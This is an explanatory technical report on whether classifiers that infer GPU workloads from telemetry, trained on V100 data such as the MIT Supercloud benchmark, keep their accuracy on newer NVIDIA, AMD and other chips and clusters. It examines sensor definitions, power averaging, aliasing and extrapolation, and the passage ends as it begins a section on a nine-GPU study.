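# Do GPU workload classifiers still work on new hardware and other clusters?

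## What does a GPU workload classifier learn, and what would it mean for it to transfer?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in modern artificial intelligence. A GPU workload classifier is a program that infers what job a GPU is running without examining the job's code, data or model. It uses telemetry, which is regular readings of the chip's power draw, temperature, memory use and level of activity.

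Operators of shared computer clusters would like a workload classifier to match jobs to suitable machines and detect forbidden jobs. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) gives cryptocurrency mining and password cracking as examples of forbidden jobs. Researchers in AI governance hope that a regulator could use a classifier to find out, without seeing anything confidential, whether a monitored chip is training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) addresses this use.

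For either purpose, someone has to train the classifier on labeled jobs run on particular chips, and chips change every few years. The best-known public benchmark contains data from NVIDIA V100 cards in a single cluster, whereas current AI work runs on NVIDIA's A100, H100, H200 and B200 and on other makers' hardware. A classifier transfers if it stays as accurate on new hardware or another cluster with little or no retraining. The source is the hardware and cluster where its training data was collected, and the target is the hardware and cluster where it is later used.

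### From readings to a label

Monitoring software records one number from each GPU sensor at a fixed interval. One execution of a job, called a run, produces a table with a row for each reading time and a column for each sensor. The analyst divides the table into short windows of equal length and usually summarizes each one as a few dozen features, such as mean power or the strength of a repeating cycle. The classifier is a function from features to a label. To fit it, the analyst supplies many windows whose labels are known, and an algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs mostly match those labels.

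Rahman and Tajdari, for instance, record nine readings every second and divide them into 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds. Features from each window go to a random forest of 400 decision trees, which vote on whether to label the window "training" or "not training".

Level features depend on absolute size, such as mean watts or megabytes in use. Shape features depend only on the pattern over time, such as periodicity or variation relative to the mean. A classifier fitted to level features from V100 telemetry may learn that VGG-19, an image-recognition network, tends to keep a card near a certain wattage. That wattage depends partly on VGG-19 and partly on the V100, the software version and the cooling of the room. If only the network varies in the training data, fitting cannot separate these effects.

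Two NVIDIA interfaces supply most such readings. NVIDIA describes one of them, the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), as a programming interface for monitoring and managing data-center GPUs. It underlies nvidia-smi, the company's command-line monitoring tool. NVML readings add little overhead but are coarse. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* reference defines GPU utilization as the percentage of the past sample period during which at least one kernel, a function running on the GPU, was executing. A kernel that runs without pause therefore produces a reading of 100%, whether it uses a small part of the chip or all of it. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product.

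The NVIDIA Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) offers finer counters. NVIDIA defines one of them as the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores, the units built for matrix multiplication, were active, averaged over an interval. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* lists similar counters for the chip's general processors and for its memory, which in practice moves data in at most about 80% of cycles. These counters reflect a job's arithmetic more directly than utilization does, but they are more trouble to run. In *AI-Enabling Workloads on Large-Scale GPU-Accelerated System*, Li, Arora and colleagues drew on their experience operating a large cluster and found that both DCGM and nvidia-smi needed tuning for production use, since careless logging can overload a shared file system. The V100 benchmark contains only nvidia-smi readings.

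### The V100 benchmark

The benchmark's hardware is TX-GAIA, a supercomputer that MIT Lincoln Laboratory unveiled in 2019, according to MIT. Its GPU section has 224 nodes with two 32 GB V100 cards each, or 448 cards in all. Samsi and colleagues set the job scheduler to run nvidia-smi on every GPU assigned to a job, taking a reading every 100 milliseconds until the job ended. They published the logs, and Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned a labeled part of them into a public contest in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. In *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force*, Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues (2025), who include several of the contest's organizers, still count the collection among the most detailed open workload datasets.

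The labeled part holds 3,430 training jobs. The organizers ran well-known neural networks themselves and labeled each job with the network's architecture. There are 26 classes: three versions of VGG, two of Inception, six of ResNet, nine of U-Net (a network for marking regions in images), the language models BERT and DistilBERT, and four graph networks. The U-Net versions account for 1,431 jobs, about 42% of the total, and the four graph networks together account for 131.

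Each example in the contest is about 60 seconds of one GPU's telemetry, stored as 540 readings from seven sensors. The sensors are GPU utilization, memory utilization, free memory, used memory, GPU temperature, memory temperature and power draw. NVIDIA defines memory utilization as the percentage of time in which the card was reading or writing its memory, although Tang and colleagues describe it as the percentage of memory utilized. A job that fills 30 GB and then leaves it untouched will therefore have memory utilization near zero. The 540 readings also hold less information than 540 independent readings would, because each utilization reading is an average over at least a sixth of a second and overlaps with its neighbors.

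Tang and colleagues released seven versions of the data: one with the first minute of each series, one with the middle minute, and five with a minute drawn at random. They then tried two ways of compressing a window's 3,780 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which windows differ most. The other method treats the window as a 540-by-7 matrix *M* and computes *M*ᵀ*M*. The result is a symmetric 7-by-7 matrix with one entry for each pair of sensors, so it has 28 distinct values. The organizers call these values variances and covariances and use them as features.

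Test accuracy in percent for the main baselines of Tang and colleagues:

| Classifier | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 28 covariance features | 81.80 | 93.02 | 90.01–90.90 |
| Random forest, PCA | 83.17 | 89.76 | 85.58–86.69 |
| Support vector machine, PCA | 82.13 | 80.84 | 75.29–76.78 |
| Support vector machine, 28 covariance features | 67.24 | 73.21 | 70.55–71.66 |
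| LSTM (a neural network that reads the series in order) | 82.57 | 92.09 | 90.81 |

An accuracy of 93% is high for 26 classes, since always naming the most common class would score about 7% if every job counted once. The LSTM figures may slightly overstate accuracy, because Tang and colleagues report the best validation accuracy that each network reached in training. The organizers suggest, plausibly, that results on opening minutes are weak because jobs start by loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whatever network follows. They trained and tested a separate model for each version of the data, so the eleven-point gap reflects how little information an opening minute contains, not the effect of moving a model from one setting to another.

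Later in 2022 the same group passed 95%. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) divided each complete run into 100 or 1,000 pieces and used the mean or standard deviation of each piece. Because this method needs the whole run, it suits auditing finished runs better than live monitoring.

### What one cluster cannot test

All of these scores come from training and testing on the same machine. The training and test windows come from the same model of card, with the same 32 GB of memory and the same cooling, and the same people chose and ran the jobs. A classifier that relied entirely on quirks of TX-GAIA would score just as well as one that had learned something general about VGG or BERT, so the scores don't show whether a classifier would transfer. Li and colleagues, who studied ordinary users' jobs on the same cluster, advise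 readers to extend their findings to other systems only with caution and further quantitative validation.

The 28 features give a concrete reason for concern. Write *m*ⱼ for the average of sensor *j* over the window and *c*ⱼₖ for the true covariance of sensors *j* and *k* within it. Then each entry of the matrix works out as

(*M*ᵀ*M*)ⱼₖ = 540 × (*c*ⱼₖ + *m*ⱼ*m*ₖ).

The covariance *c*ⱼₖ describes how two sensors move together. The product *m*ⱼ*m*ₖ depends only on their average levels, and it drops out only if the analyst first subtracts each window's own mean, which the published formula does not do. Tang and colleagues do standardize the sensors, but with averages from the whole training set, so zero means the average V100 reading on TX-GAIA. If the same job draws 200 watts more on another card, its average power shifts, and so do all seven of the 28 features that involve power. Memory raises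 a similar problem, because free and used memory add up to roughly the card's capacity. That capacity is constant in the source data, so no classifier trained on it could learn the effect of a different capacity.

There is some sign that the classifiers lean on such quantities. With XGBoost, another method built on decision trees, Tang and colleagues reached 88.47% on one of the random-minute sets and ranked the features by importance. The "variance" of power draw was in the top three, and by the formula above that feature includes the squared average power. (Another of the three involves CPU utilization, which is not among the seven sensors; memory utilization is the likely intended reading.)

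The scores may overstate performance even on TX-GAIA. A job that uses several GPUs produces several series, all with the same label. The first-minute dataset has 18,238 series from at most 3,430 jobs, an average of more than five per job. Li and colleagues found that the active GPUs in multi-GPU jobs on this cluster tend to consume similar resources, so series from one job can be nearly identical. If one is in the 80% used for training and another is in the 20% used for testing, the classifier can label the test series correctly by matching it to the training series from the same job.

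We cannot establish whether this happened in the contest, because Tang and colleagues do not say whether they kept jobs together, and the files they describe contain readings and labels but no job numbers. The file sizes do suggest a split by individual series. In all seven datasets the test part is exactly 20% of the series, rounded up, which a split by whole jobs would match every time only by luck. The evidence is stronger for the follow-up, because Weiss and colleagues name the routine they used, StratifiedShuffleSplit from scikit-learn, which balances the classes without regard to which job a series came from.

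At most 3,430 of the 18,238 series can be the only one from their job, so at least 81% have a sibling, meaning another series from the same job. In a random split by series, a test series with one sibling has an 80% chance of having that sibling in the training data, and more siblings raise the chance. On average, at least 65% of the test set would therefore have a sibling in the training set. Neither team reports a score for a split that keeps all series from a job together, so the effect of this overlap on their results is unknown. Such a split is feasible because the raw traces that Samsi and colleagues published include anonymized job numbers.

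The labeled jobs also differ from the jobs that users ordinarily run on the same cluster. Li and colleagues studied 47,120 GPU jobs and found that the processors were busy only 16% of the time in the median job, and that many jobs were used to write or debug code. The contest jobs are standard networks that the organizers deliberately ran. Good accuracy on them therefore doesn't establish good accuracy on TX-GAIA's ordinary jobs, even on the same hardware.

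### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be the features of a window and *y* the type of job. The source and target have different joint distributions of *x* and *y*, and machine-learning theory classifies these shifts by which part of the distribution changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(*x*), the distribution of readings, while P(*y*|*x*), the probability of each job type given a reading, stays the same. For example, users of a second V100 cluster might feed data to their jobs efficiently enough to keep the cards at 95% utilization, while the source cluster's cards ran at around 50%. A window at 95% would imply the same job-type probabilities in both clusters, but the classifier's predictions for it would be based on few training examples.

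Label shift is a change in how common each job type is, P(*y*), while the readings each type produces stay the same. TX-GAIA's labeled set has 1,431 U-Net jobs and 189 BERT jobs, or about 7.6 to 1. If a pattern turns up three times as often in BERT windows as in U-Net windows, U-Net is still the better guess on TX-GAIA, by about 2.5 to 1, because U-Net jobs are so much more common. On a cluster where the two are equally common, BERT is the better guess by 3 to 1. A classifier that has learned the old proportions will keep guessing U-Net for this pattern and be wrong most of the time.

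In concept shift, P(*y*|*x*) changes in a way that a different mix of jobs cannot explain, so the same reading implies a different job. For example, 30 GB of memory in use nearly fills a V100 and suggests a large network or a large batch of data. On a B200, which Rahman and Tajdari list at 192 GB, a modest job could use 30 GB, which is less than a sixth of the card's memory.

Unlabeled telemetry from the target is enough to detect covariate shift, for example by comparing its distribution of watts with the original one. It can also reveal label shift, provided each job type looks the same as before. Detecting concept shift requires target windows with known labels, and this shift is the most direct risk from a new chip when the features are levels. A new cluster is likely to bring a mixture of all three.

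### How hard is the test?

Published accuracies for GPU workload classifiers come from tests of very unequal difficulty. The table orders them from mildest to most severe.

| Test | New to the classifier | Still shared with the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | The individual window or series | Possibly the run itself; workload, GPU model, cluster |
| Unseen run | The run | Workload, GPU model, cluster |
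| Unseen workload | The program | GPU model, cluster, set of labels |
| Unseen GPU model | The chip | Most workloads, often the software and the monitoring setup |
| Unseen cluster | Software, cooling, users, monitoring, often the chip | At best the set of labels |

The MIT scores belong in the top row or, if the organizers didn't split jobs between training and test data, in the second. Rahman and Tajdari assign each whole run to one of five groups, so no run supplies both training and test windows. This precaution is essential because their windows overlap by half, and a random split would put the same seconds of telemetry in both sets.

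Testing a classifier on an unseen workload is fair only if one of its labels covers that workload. A classifier with the 26 MIT classes has no correct answer for a network outside the list, and the list contains no current large language model. A classifier that only decides whether a workload is training can be tested this way, and Rahman and Tajdari report an average accuracy of 97.6% when they hold out one ordinary workload at a time. In their leave-one-GPU-out test, they train on eight GPU models and test on the ninth, and accuracy exceeds 99% for every held-out GPU model.

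So in their data an unfamiliar program was harder to classify than an unfamiliar chip, which reverses the order of two rows in the table. This is probably because the same team ran many of the same scripts on the other eight GPU models, so the classifier could still learn those jobs when one model was left out. The table's order is a rough guide to how much has changed. A classifier that passes the workload test and the GPU test separately may still fail on an unfamiliar program running on an unfamiliar chip, which is the usual situation on a new cluster.

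Interpreting the size of an accuracy drop also requires a baseline, because the target's jobs may be harder to tell apart by any method, for example if they are all variants of one architecture. Comparing the transferred classifier with one trained on the target and tested on the same windows separates that difficulty from a failure to transfer.

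## What changes in the telemetry when the same job runs on a different chip?

Suppose a researcher trains a neural network on a V100 and then runs the same script, with the same data and batch size, on an A100, an H100 and a B200. Each training step involves the same calculation on all four chips, but nearly every column of the telemetry changes. The newer chips have higher power limits and more memory, and they finish each step sooner. NVIDIA has also changed its measuring instruments between generations, so two chips that behaved identically could produce different readings.

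### The hardware

The figures below come from NVIDIA's data sheets for the V100 (NVIDIA, 2018) and its successor, the A100. PCIe cards fit a slot in an ordinary server, while SXM modules sit on a special board that can supply more power. Thermal design power (TDP) is the chip's sustained power limit. Throughput is in trillions of operations per second.

| | V100 PCIe | V100 SXM2 | A100 40 GB PCIe | A100 80 GB SXM |
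|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDP | 250 W | 300 W | 250 W | 400 W |
| Memory | 16 or 32 GB | 16 or 32 GB | 40 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,555 GB/s | 2,039 GB/s |
| 64-bit, general cores | 7 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 32-bit, general cores | 14 | 15.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| TF32, tensor cores | none | none | 156 | 156 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 112 | 125 | 312 | 312 |
| 8-bit integer, tensor cores | none | none | 624 | 624 |

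When a job that uses 32-bit arithmetic moves from a V100 to an A100, its measured tensor-core activity can rise from zero. The V100's tensor cores accept only 16-bit numbers, according to slides from the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory (ALCF, 2021). With the A100, NVIDIA introduced TF32, a shortened 32-bit format that allows the job to use the tensor cores if its software permits it.

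Over four generations of AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, the power limit (TDP) has risen from 300 W to more than 1,400 W, according to *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The H100 and H200 in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) both have a TDP of 700 W. Memory has grown too. The B200 has 192 GB, six times as much as the largest V100.

GPUs with the same name can have different power ranges. NVIDIA sells the A100 in versions rated at 250, 300 and 400 W, so the wattages in a classifier's training data from one site's A100s may differ from those at another site. Operators can also lower the limit. In the 2026 comparison of the H100 and H200, both chips ran at caps from 200 W upward.

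### One job on four chips

The speedup of a step on a new chip depends on what limited it on the old one. The A100's 16-bit throughput is 2.5 times that of the V100 SXM2, but the memory bandwidth of the 40 GB version is only 1.7 times as high. ALCF's slides show speedups of 1.5 to 2.1 times on nine scientific programs. The time the GPU spends waiting for data from the CPU or disk doesn't shrink.

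The timings in the next table are invented for illustration. On the V100, each step takes 300 milliseconds of GPU work and 100 milliseconds of waiting for data. The GPU work runs 2.5 times faster on the A100, and its time then halves with each later chip, while the wait stays the same.

| Chip | GPU work | Whole step | GPU utilization | Steps per second | Apparent cycles per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
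| V100 | 300 ms | 400 ms | 75% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A100 | 120 ms | 220 ms | 55% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| H100 | 60 ms | 160 ms | 38% | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| B200 | 30 ms | 130 ms | 23% | 7.7 | 2.3 |

GPU utilization falls from 75% to 23%, even though the job is unchanged. Utilization is the share of time in which any kernel is running, and a faster chip spends more of its time waiting. A classifier that associates 75% with this network and 23% with, say, interactive debugging would mislabel the job for a reason unrelated to power or memory.

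The last column assumes that monitoring software takes ten readings a second. Readings show a cycle's true frequency only if there are at least two per cycle, so the limit here is five cycles a second. Faster cycles appear at a false frequency, an effect known as aliasing. At ten readings a second, a cycle of frequency *f* between 5 and 10 appears at 10 − *f*. The B200's 7.7 steps a second therefore appear as 2.3, close to the V100's true 2.5. A shape feature based on periodicity would match the B200 to the V100 only because of aliasing, and would fail to match the A100, whose frequency is measured correctly.

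The same job generally draws more power on average on a chip with a higher TDP, but the increase is not proportional. Suppose the V100 draws 280 W while working and 60 W while waiting, and the H100 draws 650 W and 100 W (again, invented numbers). With the timings in the table, the V100 averages 225 W, or 75% of its 300 W TDP, and the H100 averages about 306 W, or 44% of its 700 W TDP. A developer who divides power by TDP will therefore still get different values for the same job on the two cards.

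Power draw depends on the data as well as the program. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* reports that filling arrays with random numbers instead of a constant changed power draw by up to 100 W, a third of a V100's entire range, because random numbers make more transistors switch. These were benchmark programs, and a training job's data is never constant, so the effect in practice is probably smaller.

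When a job moves to a card with more memory, free memory rises while used memory stays roughly constant, as long as nobody raises the batch size to fill the extra space. A job that occupies 12 GB leaves 20 GB free on a 32 GB V100, 68 GB free on an 80 GB card and 180 GB free on a B200.

Even the reading for used memory depends on how the system manages GPU memory. In some newer systems, the operating system treats the GPU as a "NUMA node" and manages its memory as part of the computer's own. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, the reference for NVML's monitoring functions, such a system typically doesn't release GPU memory when a program ends, and it may use that memory for other purposes when memory runs short. The reading can therefore include gigabytes unrelated to the current job.

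Temperature depends at least as much on the cooling as on the chip. The quantity reported can also change. NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi describes a newer reading called T.Limit, the margin in degrees below the maximum operating temperature, which falls as the chip heats up. If a pipeline put T.Limit in the column that held ordinary temperatures in the V100 data, higher values would indicate a cooler chip instead of a hotter one.

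### The power sensor

The method of measurement has changed more for power than for any other reading, and NVIDIA documents the changes only in part. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs from 12 generations to work out how the power sensor behaves. They wrote a program that alternates between heavy arithmetic and sleep, which makes power rise and fall in a square wave of known timing. They found how often the sensor updates by measuring how long each reading stayed the same.

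To find how much time each reading covers, they ran square waves slightly out of step with the updates. They then simulated a sensor that averages over a window of adjustable length, and searched for the length that best reproduced the real readings. For 20 GPUs that they could handle directly, they also compared the readings with those from an external meter.

Power readings by chip, as measured by Yang and colleagues:

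| Chip and setting | New value every | Each value averages |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, "instant" option | 100 ms | 25 ms |
| H100, default option | 100 ms | 1,000 ms |

The power sensor covers half of the running time on a V100 and a quarter on an A100. On the A100, it misses 75 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond interval, so the power column doesn't include activity during that time. In one test, the same short program, run four times within 325 milliseconds on an A100, produced readings from 80 W to 200 W. Long windows average out some of this error, but a job whose cycle is close to 100 milliseconds can stay synchronized with the sensor, so that successive readings sample the same phase of the cycle. With a 100-millisecond load, the error in energy measurements had a standard deviation of up to 30%.

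The H100's default setting has the opposite fault. A one-second average discards nearly all detail within the second. For a smooth cycle of frequency *f*, averaging over a window of length *T* multiplies the height of the swings by

|sin(π*fT*)| / (π*fT*).

For the invented job in the table above, the V100's 10-millisecond window preserves 99.9% of the power swing at 2.5 steps a second, while the H100's default window preserves 3.6% at 6.25 steps a second. If the H100's actual power swings by 200 W within each step, its default readings swing by about 7 W.

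This affects even relative variation and periodicity, the features that look most portable because they don't depend on absolute watts. A V100-trained classifier would receive an H100 trace with almost no variation between steps, and might misclassify a training job as some steadier kind of work. Switching to the "instant" reading largely fixes this, since a 25-millisecond window preserves 96% of the swing in the same example. Aliasing remains, because new values still arrive only ten times a second.

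NVIDIA states in its documentation that its main power call returns a one-second average on the Ampere generation and later, except on the A100's chip, where it returns "instantaneous" power. The measurements match the one-second default but show a 25-millisecond average on the A100's chip. On other Ampere cards, such as the RTX 3090, the averaging window of the default reading changed with the driver. It was one second until March 2023, 100 milliseconds under driver version 530, and one second again afterwards. Two logs from the same card can therefore differ because of a driver update.

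Yang and colleagues published before the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, so the aliasing figure for the B200 is based on more general statements. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an external measuring device, reports that NVIDIA's sensors update about ten times a second. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in training, uses the same figure and measures each piece of work repeatedly for five seconds to get a stable result. The one-second average is also still in use, but *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) rejects it as too slow to capture short phases of a language model's work and uses NVIDIA's energy counter instead.

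That counter accumulates the total energy used, in millijoules. Dividing the difference between two readings by the time between them gives average power over an interval the analyst chooses. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) recommends this method because modern GPUs smooth their power readings with a moving average. For a classifier, the same interval can also be used on every chip that has the counter. The method can't be applied to the older data in the MIT benchmark, which records power but not energy.

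Power readings also have an error that varies unpredictably from card to card, even within one model. NVIDIA's manual gives an accuracy of ±5 W, but Yang and colleagues found an error of roughly ±5% of the power drawn, which would be 35 W on an H100 at its limit. The error is almost perfectly linear for a given card, so comparing two jobs on the same card is reliable. The error is small compared with the move from 300 W to 700 W, but it limits how finely any classifier can distinguish workloads by absolute watts.

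In the newest systems, hardware can alter the power draw itself. Large training jobs make thousands of GPUs pause and resume together, which strains the electricity grid. NVIDIA says its GB300 system reduces this strain through power smoothing. When a GPU goes idle, a circuit called a power burner keeps drawing power, then lowers the draw gradually if work doesn't resume. The operator sets the minimum draw, or floor. In an example in the nvidia-smi manual, a 1,000 W module with a 50% floor would not drop below 500 W.

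With smoothing on, the dips between phases of a job become shallower or disappear, and changing the averaging window cannot recover them because the power draw itself is flatter. The operator controls this setting, so two clusters with identical GB300s could produce different power traces from the same job. Utilization and memory readings would still show the pauses.

### Utilization and the finer counters

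NVML defines utilization the same way across generations, but the sample period varies by product. NVIDIA lists periods from a sixth of a second to a full second. A 100-millisecond pause lowers a reading by 60 percentage points with the shortest period and by 10 with the longest. Mean utilization over a long window is the same either way, but the variation around the mean differs, so a shape feature again reflects the sample period as well as the job.

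DCGM's counters are more specific. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) lists those that Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, records from its A100s. Several concern the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks of processing units that make up most of a GPU. "SM active" is the fraction of time in which an SM has at least one group of threads assigned to it, averaged over all SMs. An SM counts as active even when its threads are stalled waiting for memory. There are also counters for the tensor cores and memory, and one each for the 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit units.

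All of these readings are fractions of what the particular chip can do. To estimate a job's rate of arithmetic, Cankur and colleagues multiply the activity fraction by the chip's peak throughput. For 16-bit work on tensor cores, 25% activity on a V100 SXM2 is about 31 trillion operations a second (0.25 × 125), and so is 10% activity on an A100 (0.10 × 312). A classifier that uses the raw fraction treats these two cases as different. It also treats 25% activity as the same on both chips, although the A100 is doing two and a half times as many operations a second. The conversion is easy with the data sheets if the developer knows which chip and number format produced the reading.

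Until recently, these finer counters required DCGM. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes GPM, a newer part of NVML that offers SM utilization, tensor activity by number format and traffic between GPUs without extra software. NVIDIA supports GPM only from the Hopper generation on, starting with the H100. A classifier built on GPM counters therefore can't use V100 or A100 data from the same interface, and one built on the MIT data would need retraining to use the new counters.

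GPM also has a "GPU utilization" metric, which differs from the nvidia-smi metric of the same name. It comes from hardware counters that accumulate continuously, whereas nvidia-smi relies on samples and rounds to a whole percentage. Over four weeks on 208 H100s, Wassermann and colleagues found that power draw had a correlation of 0.79 with nvidia-smi's utilization, 0.86 with GPM's, and 0.95 with SM utilization.

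They also noticed that SM utilization sometimes exceeded GPU utilization, even though an SM can't be busy when no kernel is running. This happens because SM utilization is measured in clock cycles and GPU utilization in time. For example, if an H100 works half the time at 1,900 MHz and idles the other half at 345 MHz, it is busy for 50% of the time but 85% of the cycles. Correcting for clock speed reduced the average disagreement between SM utilization and NVIDIA's detailed profiling tool from 28 percentage points to about 2.

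Clock speeds vary even without pauses. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports that an H100 repeating one large matrix multiplication ran at between 1,201 and 1,558 MHz as it managed its power and heat. By contrast, sample output in NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry with AIPerf*, a guide to monitoring during benchmarks, shows an H100 serving a small language model at a constant 1,980 MHz. The clock reading is a momentary sample, while tensor activity is an average over the collection interval, so multiplying or dividing one by the other adds noise. The fleet study found this noise negligible for averages over several minutes. Workload classifiers usually use windows of 30 or 60 seconds, which average out less of the noise.

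### What a V100-trained classifier does with the new readings

Developers usually standardize each reading before training by subtracting the mean of the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose power in the V100 data has a mean of 150 W and a standard deviation of 70 W. A V100 SXM2 at its 300 W limit then has a standardized value of (300 − 150)/70 = 2.1. An H100 at 600 W has a value of (600 − 150)/70 = 6.4, three times as far from the mean as the V100.

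Free memory behaves similarly. If it has a mean of 20 GB and a standard deviation of 8 GB on the 32 GB card, the job that uses 12 GB has a standardized value of zero there. On an 80 GB card, the same job leaves 68 GB free, and the value rises to (68 − 20)/8 = 6, while the value for used memory stays at zero. The two readings always added up to 32 GB in the training data, so the classifier was never trained on an average value for one combined with an extreme value for the other.

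The covariance features in the MIT contest make the problem worse because they include the product of average levels. A window with an average standardized power of 6.4 contributes about 41 to the power entry, compared with 1 for a window one standard deviation above the mean.

What happens next depends on the type of classifier. A decision tree compares a feature with a series of thresholds, all of which lie within the range of the training data. If no V100 reading exceeded 300 W, no threshold does either, and the tree treats 310 W and 690 W identically. Every busy H100 ends up in the branch for the most power-hungry V100 jobs. The error is bounded, since a reading can't push the tree beyond that branch, but power no longer helps to tell busy jobs apart. A random forest has the same limitation in each of its trees. Its trees may even agree unanimously, so a strong majority is no sign that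 the window is familiar. (This is the case of a single source card. Rahman and Tajdari train their forest on several GPU models, which gives it thresholds over a wider range.)

A support vector machine scores a new window by its similarity to stored training examples. A common similarity function is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ*d*²), where *d* is the distance between two windows and γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. With seven standardized features and γ = 1/7, two V100 windows that differ by one standard deviation in every feature have a similarity of 0.37. The H100 window with 600 W and 68 GB free has a similarity of at most 0.004 to any possible V100 window. The terms that depend on the data are then nearly zero, so the classifier's fixed constants determine the label, and almost every H100 window gets the same one.

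How a neural network extrapolates depends on its design. Many networks use units whose output grows in proportion to the input. If each standard deviation of power multiplies the odds of some class by 2.7, then a shift of 6.4 standard deviations multiplies them by about 600. That raises a probability of 50% to 99.8%, so the network produces a wrong answer with high confidence.

The LSTM in the MIT contest instead uses gates, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1 and flatten near those limits. For a simple gate that receives only standardized power, a rise from 150 W to 300 W moves the output from 0.50 to 0.90. The same 150 W increase from 500 W to 650 W moves it only from 0.993 to 0.999. The network therefore barely responds to changes in power in the range where an H100 does most of its heavy work.

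### Chips from AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD's GPUs have their own monitoring interface, amd-smi, and NVIDIA's AIPerf tool can collect readings from both makers' GPUs. The AIPerf guide uses separate names for AMD readings because the two makers' sensors don't always measure the same physical quantity. NVIDIA warns users not to compare the two platforms without first checking the workload, the collection software and how the readings are defined.

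| Quantity | NVIDIA reading | Nearest AMD reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Power draw | Current socket power | The AIPerf tool substitutes an average if the current value is missing |
| Energy | Total energy used | Energy accumulator | Both cumulative; AMD's needs multiplying by a resolution factor |
| Activity | GPU or SM utilization | Graphics-engine activity | Measured at different scopes |
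| Memory traffic | Memory utilization | Memory-controller activity | Similar purpose, separate definitions |
| Memory in use | Memory used | Video memory used | Close match |
| Temperature | GPU die | Junction, or hotspot if unavailable | Different points on the chip |
| Throttling | Time spent throttled | On or off at the moment of reading | AMD's must be averaged to give a share of time |
| Video encoding | Utilization of the encoder | None on data-center GPUs | No counterpart |

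Energy and memory in use are the safest metrics to compare between NVIDIA and AMD chips. AMD's *Power Queries* documents the energy accumulator with its resolution and a timestamp, which an analyst needs to calculate average power. Activity is the riskiest metric to compare. The plots in the AIPerf guide carry a note that the two makers' values are not comparable, yet the guide's feature table lists AMD's graphics activity as the substitute for NVIDIA's SM utilization. A developer who followed only the table could merge the two columns without realizing that they measure activity differently.

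Units can vary even within one maker's tools. Older versions of AMD's software report temperature in thousandths of a degree, and newer ones report it in degrees. Mistakes of scale are also easy to overlook. The sample output in NVIDIA's guide, for example, mistakenly lists 92.7 GB in use on a card labeled as an 80 GB model.

AMD's power readings have their own delays and averaging. *PowerSensor3* noted in 2025 that researchers have examined them far less than NVIDIA's. Heidelberg University's *System-Level Power Profiling for AI Workloads at ESAIL* compared amd-smi with an external meter while a small image-recognition network ran. The amd-smi values were about 20 W lower and arrived roughly a second late. A constant delay matters little to a classifier that uses power alone, but it changes the covariance between power and utilization, which the MIT baselines use, because the two columns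 no longer rise and fall together.

The normal range of power also differs between chips. Jain and colleagues report that AMD's MI300X draws about 170 W when nearly idle. Standardized with the V100 mean and standard deviation from the example above, 170 W becomes 0.3, so a nearly idle MI300X looks like a V100 doing a typical amount of work. Jain and colleagues also recorded brief spikes above the MI300X's TDP, often when the chip moved from light to heavy work. A sensor that samples more slowly or averages its readings more heavily would miss most of these spikes.

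Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips differ even more from NVIDIA's GPUs: they are specialized AI processors, and neither NVML nor DCGM can read them. Both companies provide tools that show how busy a chip is and how much of its memory is in use, and these measurements are the natural candidates for a shared set of features. But "busy" refers to different hardware on each chip, and NVIDIA's SM counters measure blocks that TPUs and Trainium chips don't have. A developer would need to check what each company's figure counts before treating it as equivalent to GPU utilization.

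Neither of the workload classifiers described so far has been tested across chips from different makers. The MIT contest used only NVIDIA V100s, and all nine GPU models in Rahman and Tajdari's study are also NVIDIA's. Their results on held-out GPU models are therefore evidence of how well classifiers transfer between NVIDIA chips that share one monitoring interface, and can't be extended to AMD, Google or Amazon hardware.

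## How much accuracy is lost on a GPU model the classifier has never seen?

In the most direct test so far, a classifier lost almost no accuracy on GPU models it had never seen. Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model at a time out of the training data, and the classifier scored between 99.8% and 100% on the missing model. When they trained on only one GPU model, accuracy on another was above 90% for some pairs and below 50% for others. The MIT benchmark only has data from V100s, so the single-model results are a better guide to how a classifier trained on it would perform on newer GPUs.

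### Nine GPU models and 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari's June 2026 study includes nine NVIDIA GPUs from four generations, Ampere, Ada Lovelace, Hopper and Blackwell. Six are datacenter cards: two versions of the A100, two of the H100, the H200 and the B200. The other three are consumer products, the RTX 4050 Laptop, RTX 5080 and RTX 5090. The V100 belongs to an older generation, Volta.

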